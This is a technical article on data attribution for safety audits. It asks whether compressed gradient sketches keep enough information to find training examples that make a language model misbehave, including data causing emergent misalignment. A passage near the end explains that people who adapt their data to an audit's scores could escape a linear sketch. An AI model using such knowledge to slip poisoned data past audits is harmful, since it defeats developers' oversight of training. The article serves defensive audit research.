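# Do Compressed Gradient Sketches Preserve the Structure Safety Audits Need?

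## Per-example gradients and what an audit asks of them

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model. A language model learns from millions or billions of pieces of text, and when it gives a harmful answer, its developer may want to know which pieces are responsible. Most attribution methods that scale to large models use gradients, the same quantities used to train the model. Gradients are too big to store for a whole dataset, so these methods store a compressed version of each one, called a sketch. A safety audit, which here means a search of the training data for examples that make a model behave dangerously, therefore has to rely on the sketches alone.

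Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so filters that judge text by its content are not enough. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues chose gradients for safety filtering in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) because a gradient describes how an example would change the model, regardless of what the example looks like on the surface.

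### The influence score

A neural network has d adjustable numbers, called parameters, and in a large language model d is in the billions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The per-example gradient g is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the parameter increases. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, so two examples with similar gradients push the model in similar directions, even if they have no words in common.

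To investigate a behaviour, an auditor picks a query, such as a harmful answer the model gave, and computes the gradient q of the loss on that answer. When q and g point the same way, a small training step on the example also makes the harmful answer more likely. The dot product q·g measures this effect.

What the auditor would ideally know is the leave-one-out effect: the change in the query's loss if the developer retrained the model without that example. Computing it directly takes one retraining per example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics. Give one example a small extra weight ε in the average training loss. The best parameters then shift by about −εF⁻¹g, where F is the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the average loss bends in each direction. The query's loss changes by q times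 that shift. Removing one of n examples amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted rise in the query's loss is q·F⁻¹g divided by n. With a damping constant λ added so that the inversion is stable, the influence score is

q·(F + λI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix. A positive score means that the example supported the behaviour. In practice F is rarely the exact matrix of second derivatives. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, list the usual substitutes, one of which is simply the average of each training gradient multiplied by itself, ggᵀ.

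A model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates the effect of curvature. Its output is a for a common kind of input, b for a rare kind, and a + b for an input with both features. The training set has 90 common and 10 rare examples. Labels average zero in each group, so training on half the squared error sets a and b to zero. The query has both features and a target of 1, so its gradient is q = (−1, −1). Two training examples with label 1 are A, from the common group, with gradient (−1, 0), and B, from the rare group, with gradient (0, −1). The curvature is 0.9 along a and 0.1 along b.

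| | A (common) | B (rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product q·g | 1 | 1 |
| Influence score, λ = 0 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Predicted rise in query loss on removal | 0.0111 | 0.100 |
| Actual rise after refitting without it | 0.0113 | 0.117 |
| Influence score, λ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Influence score, λ = 10 | 0.092 | 0.099 |

The dot product gives A and B equal scores, but removing B affects the query about ten times as much because only nine other examples constrain b, while 89 constrain a. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points, and dividing by the curvature accounts for it.

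Suppose the model also had a third parameter that no training example touched. Its curvature would be zero, and F would have no inverse. Damping fixes that by adding λ to every direction, at a price visible in the last two rows: as λ grows it drowns the curvature, and the scores drift back towards the tie. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving the parameters away from their trained values. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, describe it as a soft limit on weak directions. A direction with curvature σ keeps the fraction σ/(σ + λ) of its undamped contribution, so at λ = 0.1 the rare direction keeps half and the common one nine tenths. (The sum of these fractions, 1.4 here, is the effective dimension, which matters later for choosing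 a sketch size.)

### Errors that exist before any compression

For B, the formula predicts a rise of 0.100, and the actual rise is 0.117. This calculation uses uncompressed gradients, so the error comes from the attribution method. It is small here because the model is linear. Koh and Liang likewise found a close match between predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that the match is often poor, mostly because the formula estimates the effect of a small adjustment near the trained parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch. They argue that the estimate is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which seems right, but even a perfect sketch would reproduce the formula's errors.

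Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the leave-one-out effect is very sensitive to randomness in retraining and tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. If a dataset holds fifty near-copies of a harmful example, removing one changes little because forty-nine remain.

Compression adds a separate error. If the toy model's gradients are stored only as the sum of their two entries, A and B both become −1, and no later calculation can tell them apart. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) theoretically analyzes the two kinds of error separately for *TRAK* (2023), a widely used attribution method that compresses gradients by random projection. Treating the network as linear introduces substantial error, but highly influential examples can still be distinguished from uninfluential ones. Projection can add significant further error, and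 if the projection is too small, the method may not identify influential examples reliably. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't cover a billion-parameter model fine-tuned (trained further) on a million examples.

### Why the gradients have to shrink

At 2 bytes per entry, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and the gradients of a million examples take 14 petabytes. A sketch that keeps 4,096 numbers per example for the whole model reduces this to about 8 gigabytes, a factor of 1.7 million. Some published sketch sizes are per layer, however. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4,096 numbers per layer as typical, which for a model with 200 layers comes to 1.6 terabytes per million examples.

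Pretraining datasets are larger still. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) used an 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million examples, and kept a sketch of 65,536 numbers for each example. At 2 bytes per number, the sketches would take up about 48 terabytes, compared with 5.8 exabytes for the full gradients.

The alternative to storage is to recompute the gradients for every new question. Choe and colleagues estimate that one such computation costs roughly as much as a full pass of training over the dataset, often more than $1 million for pretraining. So the usual pipeline pays that cost once:

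1. Run the model on each training example, compute its gradient, compress it to m numbers and discard the original.
2. Write the sketches to disk, and estimate the curvature from them.
3. When a query arrives, compress its gradient in the same way, apply the inverse of the damped curvature, and take the dot product with every stored sketch.
4. Sort the training examples by score.

Every part of the influence score now has a compressed counterpart, including the matrix to be inverted. Hu, Hu and colleagues stress that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the usual justification for random projection, concerns distances between gradients and does not by itself justify inverting the compressed matrix.

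Sketch size affects how long queries take as well as how much disk space is needed. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries in which an existing method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading stored gradients. Auditors can avoid lossy compression if they can fix all their queries in advance. The open-source attribution library *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) has a mode that streams through the training data and saves only the scores. But auditors can seldom fix all their queries in advance, because one suspicious result prompts another query, and each new batch of queries would require another pass over the data.

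### Four things an auditor may want

The most familiar task is to find a few harmful examples among millions of ordinary ones. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) uses unsafe outputs as queries and scores every training example by its influence on the likelihood of those outputs, using sketches of 8,192 numbers. Stray high scores on ordinary examples are the main concern because there are so many ordinary examples. Say a dataset of a million holds ten harmful ones. If noise from compression lifts one ordinary example in 10,000 above them, a hundred harmless examples sit at the top of the list, although the average error across the dataset may be tiny. The same paper reports that the many harmless words in a long unsafe output drown out the few that make it unsafe, a problem that even a perfect sketch would inherit.

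Harmful examples sometimes look almost exactly like harmless ones. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on the insecure set can produce emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour unrelated to programming. Sindlinger and colleagues used sentence pairs that differ in a single grammatical property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For such pairs, a sketch has to preserve the difference between the two gradients, measured along the query, and the accuracy of each gradient alone is a poor guide to whether it does. A sketch could preserve 99% of each gradient's length and still lose the whole difference if the compression discards the direction in which the two gradients differ.

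An auditor with a list of suspects may also want them ranked by effect, to decide what to remove first. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests this by removing the 30 training examples that a method ranks as most unsafe and retraining. In one of its settings, attribution improved the model's safety more than a content classifier did. Swaps near the top of the list can harm the result, even though multiplying every score by the same constant does not. Dropping the curvature correction can cause such swaps, since in the toy model B ranks above A only because of curvature. Reddy and colleagues argue that they can drop it because they use scores only for ranking. That does not follow in general, but their filter removes the top fifth of 939,343 examples, and a cut that coarse can tolerate much more misordering than a list of 30.

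The hardest claim for an audit to support is that nothing harmful is present. One missed example makes the claim false, so the relevant error is the worst underestimate of a harmful example's score, and good average accuracy provides little assurance. Some misses would occur even without sketches, because the queries cover only the behaviours the auditor thought to include and near-copies can hide one another. When filtering safety-relevant data requires very high accuracy, Quirke and colleagues suggest unrolled differentiation, which computes influence by working backwards through the entire training run and takes far more computation than looking up stored sketches.

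### How researchers measure success

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced, tests attribution against actual retraining. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half the dataset each, and train a model on each. They predict the query's output for each subset by adding up the scores of its examples, which assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times to compute the LDS for 50 queries. Unrolled differentiation scored 0.983, and an influence method with no gradient compression scored 0.257. Noise in retraining cannot explain a gap that large, so most of the shortfall must come from the influence formula and its approximate curvature. The LDS is also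 a weak test for audits because ten harmful examples in a million hardly affect a correlation over random halves of the data, so a sketch could lose all ten with almost no change in its score.

Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked examples that are of the kind sought. If seven of the top ten are harmful, precision at 10 is 0.7. The highest possible value depends on how many such examples the dataset contains. If it contains ten harmful examples, precision at 100 cannot exceed 0.1.

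The area under the precision-recall curve covers every depth of the ranking. The curve plots precision against recall, the share of all harmful examples found so far, as one moves down the list. A random ranking scores about the base rate, which is 0.00001 for ten harmful examples in a million. This is a much harsher test than the more common area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful example outranks a random harmless one, where chance is 0.5. On the matched code, Reddy and colleagues report AUCs of 0.604 for one model and 0.865 for another. The higher figure is clear evidence of a signal, but with a million harmless examples, the same AUC would leave on average 135,000 of them ranked above each harmful one.

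For models too expensive to retrain, Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved example, record the gain in the probability of the query's text, and average the gains over the top ten examples for each query. This measures the effect of adding an example after training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start. The score also covers only retrieved examples, so it misses any harmful example that the sketch ranks too low to be retrieved.

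## What random projection guarantees for similarities between gradients

Retraining tests combine the error from the attribution formula with the error from compression. For random projection, the simplest kind of compression, we can derive the compression error separately.

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a matrix P with m rows and d columns, so each of the m numbers in the sketch Pg is a random weighted sum of all d entries of g. In the Gaussian version, the entries of P are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Another common version uses random signs, +1/√m or −1/√m. The pipeline draws P without looking at any gradient and applies the same P to every training example and every query. (Large models need sparse or two-sided variants, which cost less to apply.)

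The similarities here are the dot product q·g, without correction for curvature, and the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both gradients to length 1.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Take any n points with d coordinates each, and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1/2. The lemma, which Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984, guarantees a map into m dimensions, with m of order (log n)/ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

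(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Px − Py‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

where ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of x. The original dimension d does not affect m, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs no longer a sketch than one with 7 million.

*Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) gives the standard proof. For any vector, a random P preserves the squared length to within a fraction ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that m is of order log(1/δ)/ε². A set of n points has about n²/2 differences between pairs, so if δ is smaller than 2/n², there is a positive chance that P preserves all of them. Because log(n²) is 2 log n, m grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

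*Spokes* (2026), which uses projected gradients to choose pretraining data, gives a version with explicit constants. It requires m to be at least (4 + 2β) ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3) for a failure probability of at most n^(−β). For a million gradients and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, m = 4,096 guarantees that squared distances are preserved to within about 22%. Guaranteeing 10% requires an m of about 17,800.

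Attribution needs dot products, and a short identity supplies them. For vectors u and v of length 1,

4 Pu·Pv = ‖P(u + v)‖² − ‖P(u − v)‖²

If P changes each squared length on the right by at most a fraction ε, the total error is at most ε(‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖²), which equals 4ε. Dividing by 4 and restoring the original lengths gives

|Pg·Pq − g·q| ≤ ε‖g‖‖q‖

*Dimensionality Reduction of Affine Variational Inequalities Using Random Projections* (2014) shows that this holds for a single pair with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε²/2 − ε³/3)m/2).

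Random projection bounds the error in a distance relative to that distance, but it bounds the error in a dot product relative to the product of the two gradients' lengths, however small the dot product is. If two unit gradients have a dot product of 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the sketched dot product can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.06, so an example that slightly supports a behaviour may appear to oppose it.

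Preserving rankings is harder still. *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (Sao, 2026) shows that a relative error of ε guarantees the order of two squared distances only if their difference, divided by their sum, exceeds ε. For unit gradients, the squared distance to the query is 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine. A weak match with a cosine of 0.05 has a squared distance of 1.9, and an unrelated example has one of 2, so ε must be below 0.026 to guarantee that the match ranks first. With the constants from *Spokes*, guaranteeing such an error for a million gradients takes about 257,000 numbers per example.

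Sao also constructs a map that meets the lemma's bound while destroying all the information. It replaces each of n random high-dimensional points with an independent random vector. All the distances are nearly equal to one another both before and after the replacement, so the bound holds with high probability. A real random projection retains more information, but checking that a sketch preserves distances doesn't establish that it preserves rankings.

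### Whether a better map could use fewer numbers

In the worst case, m can't be much smaller than the lemma's value. Larsen and Nelson proved that for almost any useful ε there are sets of n points for which every map that meets the lemma's bound, linear or not, needs m of order (log n)/ε². They had already proved a similar limit for linear maps, the kind gradient sketches use, in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014). Because m grows with 1/ε², halving the error takes four times the storage.

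For dot products, Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, found sets of n points that need at least log(2 + ε²n)/ε² dimensions, up to a constant factor, to keep every dot product within ε of its original value. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that a linear map can always achieve this dimension, up to a constant factor. For a million gradients and ε = 0.05, the logarithm in this bound is 7.8, compared with 13.8 for log n.

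An attribution pipeline can't easily get that saving, because Jain's map depends on the points, and the pipeline needs P before it computes the first gradient. For a random P chosen without seeing the data, Larsen and Nelson cite a limit of order log(1/δ)/ε² for each vector, which random projection already achieves. All of these limits apply to the hardest sets of points. Real gradients may be easier to compress, and low-rank methods try to exploit that by fitting the map to the data.

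### The typical error

The lemma bounds the worst error among all pairs. For a Gaussian projection, the typical error has an exact formula. Let w be one row of P multiplied by √m, so that its entries are standard normal, and let a = w·g and b = w·q. Then a and b are jointly normal with mean zero, variances ‖g‖² and ‖q‖², and covariance g·q, so the mean of ab is g·q. The sketched inner product Pg·Pq is the average of m such products, so its mean is also g·q.

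For jointly normal a and b, the mean of a²b² is ‖g‖²‖q‖² + 2(g·q)². Subtracting the square of the mean of ab leaves the variance of one product, and averaging m independent rows divides it by m:

Var(Pg·Pq) = (‖g‖²‖q‖² + (g·q)²)/m

For random signs, *Bridging Dense and Sparse Maximum Inner Product Search* (2023) derives the same expression with an extra term, −2Σgᵢ²qᵢ², inside the brackets. Random signs are therefore never noisier than Gaussian entries, and are almost as noisy when the gradients are spread over many parameters.

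Two unit gradients with little in common have a dot product near zero, so the standard deviation of their sketched dot product is about 1/√m. At m = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

The noise is about 0.016 when 4,096 numbers cover the whole model. If a pipeline instead keeps 4,096 numbers for each of 200 layers, with an independent projection per layer, and the gradients are spread evenly across the layers, the noise falls by a factor of √200 to about 0.001. But if nearly all of both gradients is in one layer, the noise stays near 0.016. Published sketch sizes are therefore hard to compare without knowing how the gradient is divided among layers.

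Measurements on language models fit the formula fairly well. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) compared sketched gradient dot products with exact ones for five projection methods. For three of them, sketches of 1,024 numbers were enough for a correlation of 0.95, and 8,192 were enough for 0.99. If the noise variance falls as 1/m, that improvement should take 5.3 times as many numbers. The reported increase is eightfold because all the reported sizes are powers of two, and 8 is the next power of two above 5.3.

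*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) ran a similar check on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using gradients of small adapter matrices added for fine-tuning. For a single query, the rank correlation between projected and exact cosines was 0.955 with 8,192 numbers per projected gradient and 0.974 with 65,536. The formula suggests a larger improvement, to above 0.99. The gap may be because rank correlation counts swaps among the many examples whose scores are almost tied.

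Sao's theory predicts a much worse result in the idealised case where points spread equally in all directions. The expected rank correlation (Kendall's, which compares correctly and wrongly ordered pairs) is then about (2/π)√(m/d). With d = 7 billion parameters and m = 4,096 numbers in the sketch, that is 0.0005, so the order is almost random. Real gradients clearly don't spread this evenly, since some pairs are much more similar than others and the sketch captures those large differences. But the idealised case still describes the unrelated examples in a dataset fairly well, because their true cosines are all so small that noise determines their order.

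### One rare example among a million

Suppose a dataset holds a million ordinary examples unrelated to the query and one harmful example whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the query's gradient. All gradients have length 1. With exact gradients, the harmful example ranks first.

After projection, the scores of unrelated examples follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. The largest of n such scores is typically about √(2 ln n / m). For a million examples and m = 4,096, this is 0.08, which is higher than the match's score of 0.05.

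| Sketch size m (whole model) | Noise in each cosine | Largest of a million unrelated scores | Unrelated scores above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.12 | 11,800 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 | 690 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 3 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.041 | fewer than 0.001 |

Increasing the sketch from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers sharply reduces how many unrelated gradients are expected to outscore the match, because the tail of a bell curve falls off so fast. For the match to score above all n unrelated gradients, the sketch length m has to exceed 2 ln n / c², where c is the match's true cosine, which is about 11,000 here.

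The match's own score is noisy too. At m = 11,000 it has only about an even chance of landing above 0.05, and a margin of two standard deviations would take about 21,000 numbers. At m = 4,096, 690 unrelated examples typically score higher than the match, but in one projection out of twenty, error lowers the match's score enough that 60,000 or more do. A shortlist chosen for exact rescoring would then miss the match unless it held more than 60,000 examples.

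Rarity does not increase the error. The projection P does not depend on the data, so the score of a one-off example gets the same noise as the score of an example with thousands of near-copies. Noise is more likely to hide a match when the similarity is weak or there are many competitors, and weak similarity raises the required m far more. Going from a million examples to a billion raises it from about 11,000 to about 16,600, while reducing the cosine from 0.05 to 0.02 with a million examples raises it to 69,000. Extra queries count as extra competitors. A thousand queries against a million examples produce a billion scores, so keeping noise below 0.05 in all of them also requires an m of about 16,600.

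A cosine of 0.05 is plausible for a real but weak relationship between two examples' gradients. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured cosines between sets of question-answering examples. The cosines averaged about zero for sets that shared neither a task nor a type of answer format, and near 0.4 for sets that shared a type of format. The 0.4 average was measured after a correction that removes the variation among individual examples, so cosines between individual pairs are lower. If examples within each set had an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, a corrected cosine of 0.4 would correspond to a raw cosine of 0.04.

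The same finding points to a separate problem in the attribution method. If harmless examples in the query's format have true cosines above 0.05, they outrank the match even with exact gradients.

Averaging the gradients of several queries for the same behaviour can strengthen the match. Suppose ten harmful answers have gradients at right angles to one another, and the hidden example has a cosine of 0.05 with each. Its cosine with their average is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16, so the required m drops tenfold to about 1,100. The gain is smaller if the queries resemble one another, and there may be no gain if the example is related to only one of them.

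The calculation also treats the errors of different examples as independent, which is only approximately true. Every score uses the same P and the same query sketch, so examples with similar gradients get similar errors. A dataset with many near-copies therefore behaves like a smaller one, and its largest stray score tends to be lower. But when noise lifts one of the copies above the match, it tends to lift the others too.

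### Two examples that are nearly the same

Shared error is a great help when the task is to compare two similar examples. Suppose their gradients g and g′ have length 1 and lie 0.1 apart, which means a cosine of 0.995. Because both pass through the same projection,

Pg·Pq − Pg′·Pq = P(g − g′)·Pq

The difference between the two scores is therefore also a sketched dot product, in which one vector has length 0.1. By the variance formula, the noise in this difference is about 0.1/√m. At m = 4,096 that is 0.0016, a tenth of the noise in each score.

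Whether the sketch orders the pair correctly depends on how much of the difference lies along the query. If g − g′ has a cosine of 0.05 with q, the true scores differ by 0.005, which is 3.2 times the noise, so the sketch gets the order right in 99.9% of projections. Across 6,000 such pairs, it would misorder about four. The rare example at m = 4,096 was also 3.2 standard deviations above zero, but it failed because it was compared with a million others instead of one.

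Moving the two gradients closer together doesn't change these odds, because the difference in scores and its noise shrink in proportion. The odds get worse as the difference between the gradients becomes less aligned with the query. When the cosine between them is 0.01, the sketch orders the pair correctly only 74% of the time, and at zero the true scores are equal, so there is no order to recover. Whether a change of meaning produces a gradient difference along the query depends on the model and the attribution method, so it can't be determined from theorems about P.

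The lemma for distances also guarantees that nearly identical gradients will have distinct sketches. Its error is relative, so it preserves small distances as well as large ones. With the 22% tolerance on squared distances, gradients 0.1 apart have sketches between 0.088 and 0.110 apart.

The errors cancel only if both examples are sketched with the same projection. If a pipeline restarted halfway through a dataset with a new random seed, sketches from the two halves could not both be compared with the same query sketch. The auditor could sketch the query separately for each half, but the noise in the difference between the two scores would then be 0.022, fourteen times larger than with a shared projection. Cancellation also helps only when comparing the two examples with each other. An error of +0.03 common to both scores doesn't change their order, but it moves both far up the overall ranking.

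### Long gradients and short ones

So far every gradient has had length 1. Real gradients vary in length, and the noise in a raw dot product is proportional to the length of the training gradient. Suppose 1% of the million unrelated gradients are ten times as long as the rest. At m = 4,096, each of these 10,000 examples has noise of 0.16 in its score, and about 3,700 of them score above the match's 0.05. Only about 680 of the other 990,000 do. A small minority of long gradients can therefore push a short, relevant one far down the list.

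Long gradients tend to have larger dot products even without compression. A gradient of length 10 with a true cosine of 0.01 has a dot product of 0.1 with the query, twice that of the match. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of attribution for music-generating models, notes that a high score can come from a large norm or from close alignment. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that influence functions often return outliers and high-loss examples, while gradient cosine returns training images that look like the query.

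Ranking by cosine removes both effects, because the noise is the same size for every unrelated example and a longer gradient no longer raises the score. Kachler and colleagues choose cosine for this reason, and Kim and colleagues note that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, also uses it. Cosine also divides by the query gradient's length, which does not change the ranking for a single query. This matters only when an auditor adds up scores from several queries, because one long query gradient could otherwise dominate the sum.

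Cosine similarity ignores gradient length. An example with a longer gradient moves the model further in a training step, so the cosine does not estimate how much the example contributed. That seems acceptable for finding a hidden example, but an auditor deciding which suspects to remove first would want the lengths. Storing the exact length before compression takes one extra number per example and lets the auditor compare gradients with or without length. If the length was not stored, the sketch still gives a good estimate. Setting q = g in the variance formula gives a relative error of √(2/m) in the squared length, which at m = 4,096 is 2.2%, or about 1.1% in the length itself.

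*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) lists three forms of gradient in use: raw, scaled to unit length, and adjusted as the Adam optimiser adjusts its training steps. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, but a sketch mixes the parameters together, so a pipeline that uses Adam-adjusted gradients must adjust them before projecting. The guarantees then apply to the adjusted vectors.

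### When the data depends on the projection

The probabilities above are over the random choice of P and assume that the gradients do not depend on P. A query that an auditor writes even a year after the sketches were stored therefore has the same guarantee as the original data, as long as nothing about P influenced the query.

The condition matters because P has far fewer rows than columns, so it maps many nonzero vectors to zero. A random P is very unlikely to do this to any gradient fixed in advance, but this guarantee does not cover inputs that someone selects in response to the sketch's behaviour. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved that for any linear sketch, even one almost as long as the original vector, an efficient procedure that chooses each input based on earlier outputs can find inputs whose length the sketch gets badly wrong.

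Their procedure can use any vector, whereas training examples produce only certain gradients, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could write text that escapes a gradient audit. It does mean that the lemma offers no assurance once people can adjust their data in response to an audit's scores. Drawing a new P that they know nothing about restores the guarantee for the data as it is at that point, but requires recomputing every gradient.

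A milder dependence arises in honest audits. In the rare-example case at m = 4,096, the top-ranked example was an unrelated one whose score noise had raised to 0.08. An auditor who chooses it for its high score is choosing it partly for its error, and checking the same sketch again gives the same 0.08. A second, independent projection would most likely give it a score within 0.03 of zero.

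## How gradients are projected in large models

The error formulas for random projection assume a dense matrix P, which mixes every entry of the gradient into every number of the sketch. Choe and colleagues calculate that reducing the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter language model to about 4,000 numbers would require a 128-terabyte P. Large pipelines therefore use substitutes that need less memory, some of which have larger errors than the dense formulas predict.

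### Dense projection and the fast transform

*TRAK* uses dense projection. For each example, it takes the gradient of the model's output (the log-odds of the correct answer) and multiplies it by a Gaussian matrix P, leaving 1,000 to 20,000 numbers for the whole model. It repeats this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, with a new matrix each time, and averages the results. Averaging is meant to smooth out randomness in training, but it also reduces projection noise because the matrices are independent. A developer with only one large model can use checkpoints saved during training instead.

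Each number in the sketch takes one multiplication per parameter, so at m = 4,096 the projection usually takes more computation than the gradient itself. A program can regenerate the entries of P from a random seed instead of storing them, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

A much smaller m would take less compute, but it could make an example's real influence harder to distinguish from the scores of unrelated examples. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* shows, in a simplified setting, that projecting d parameters to m numbers shrinks an example's influence on its own prediction by a factor of about m/d, but shrinks the bound on the scores of unrelated examples by only √(m/d). Cutting m a hundredfold therefore reduces that influence about a hundredfold and the bound only tenfold. This applies to *TRAK*'s full score, which inverts a curvature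 matrix built from the sketches, but not to plain dot products.

The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform gets nearly the same result with far less arithmetic:

1. Flip the sign of each gradient entry at random.
2. Replace pairs of entries by their sum and difference, and repeat with different pairings for log₂ d rounds. Every entry then contains a bit of every original entry.
3. Keep a random m of the results, or a few sparse combinations of them.

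The mixing spreads any large entry over the whole vector, so a small sample of entries represents the total well. This takes about d log d operations instead of d × m. The transform still needs the full gradient in memory, and it runs no faster when many entries are zero.

In theory, its running time should hardly depend on m, but in one test it rose substantially. Hu and colleagues, who developed GraSS, timed the version they attribute to *TRAK*'s released code on a 13.3-million-parameter music model. The time rose from 101 seconds at m = 2,048 to 270 seconds at m = 8,192, which is closer to how a dense projection behaves.

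### The sparse transform and its collisions

The sparse transform assigns each gradient entry to a randomly chosen number in the sketch (a bucket), fixed in advance, and adds the entry to that bucket with a random sign. Sketching a gradient with d entries takes at most d additions, whatever the sketch size m, because zero entries can be skipped. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) applies this transform, called CountSketch, to quantities from a model's output layer. It proves that L nonzero entries take L updates, compared with at least L × m multiplications for a dense projection.

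Many entries collide because there are far more entries than buckets. The random signs make the errors cancel on average, and the variance of a sketched dot product is exactly the same as for dense random signs. But the errors can be distributed very differently. Suppose a training gradient has all its length in one parameter and the query gradient has all its length in another, so their dot product is 0. A dense projection to 4,096 numbers gives an error of about 0.016 in almost every draw. The sparse transform gives no error unless the two parameters share a bucket, which happens once in 4,096 draws, and then the error is +1 or −1. Since the whole dataset shares one assignment, every example that relies on the first parameter gets the same error.

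Splitting each entry over several buckets makes collisions less harmful. With four buckets per entry, a collision is about 16 times as likely, but it usually causes an error of only 1/4. Hu and colleagues often use one bucket for speed. Serious collisions are rare when a gradient is spread over millions of parameters, but some models have a few parameters with very large gradients. Chang and colleagues divide each entry by its typical size before projecting so that these parameters don't dominate the dot products. This should also reduce the harm from collisions.

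Graphics processors (GPUs) are not well suited to the sparse transform. Many threads add to the same bucket at once and have to wait for one another, especially when there are few buckets. Hu and colleagues wrote custom GPU code that is faster than dense multiplication once m reaches 256, in tests with 131,072 input entries. *FlashSketch* (2026) redesigns the sparse sketch and its GPU code together, and tests the result inside GraSS.

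The matrix in *Traceprop* (2026) is sparse in a much weaker sense. Two thirds of its entries are zero, which cuts the work only by a factor of three. Such a matrix for all the layers of a 1-billion-parameter model would still take tens of gigabytes, so *Traceprop* instead applies small sparse matrices to the two sides of each layer.

### Projecting a layer from both sides

Most parameters of a language model are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix. At each token, the layer's weight gradient is the outer product of the input activations x and the output gradient δ, which describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. Adding these products over all tokens gives the layer's gradient for the example.

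LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, compresses the two vectors before multiplying them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

1. In the forward pass, multiply each token's input activations by a random matrix with 64 rows.
2. In the backward pass, multiply each token's output gradient by another random matrix with 64 rows.
3. For each token, multiply every number from the first step by every number from the second, and add up the resulting 64 × 64 tables over the tokens.

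The result is a sketch of 4,096 numbers for the layer, and the program never builds the full gradient. The two small matrices together have 524,288 entries, compared with 69 billion for a dense P. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues put the size of the projection matrices at about 1 gigabyte.

To compute the sketch, the programmer adds a side path to each layer, consisting of the input projection, a small matrix of zeros and the output projection in reverse. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the small matrix is the sketch.

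Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. On one GPU, LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of training examples and queries per second, compared with 12.2 for EK-FAC, an influence method that uses uncompressed gradients. LoGra's stored sketches took up 3.5 terabytes. Most of the speedup comes from storing them, because EK-FAC has to recompute the training gradients for every batch of queries.

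TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also projects from both sides, a technique they credit to a 2020 paper by Pruthi and colleagues. It first pools layers into blocks and keeps 65,536 numbers for the whole model, the same total as 16 layers at 4,096 each. It also rescales each parameter's gradient before projecting. Rescaling entry by entry generally breaks the product form, so a program has to build the layer's full gradient first. Rescaling preserves the product form if each entry's scale is a row factor times a column factor. TrackStar's scales come from Adafactor, an optimiser that normally stores them in this form.

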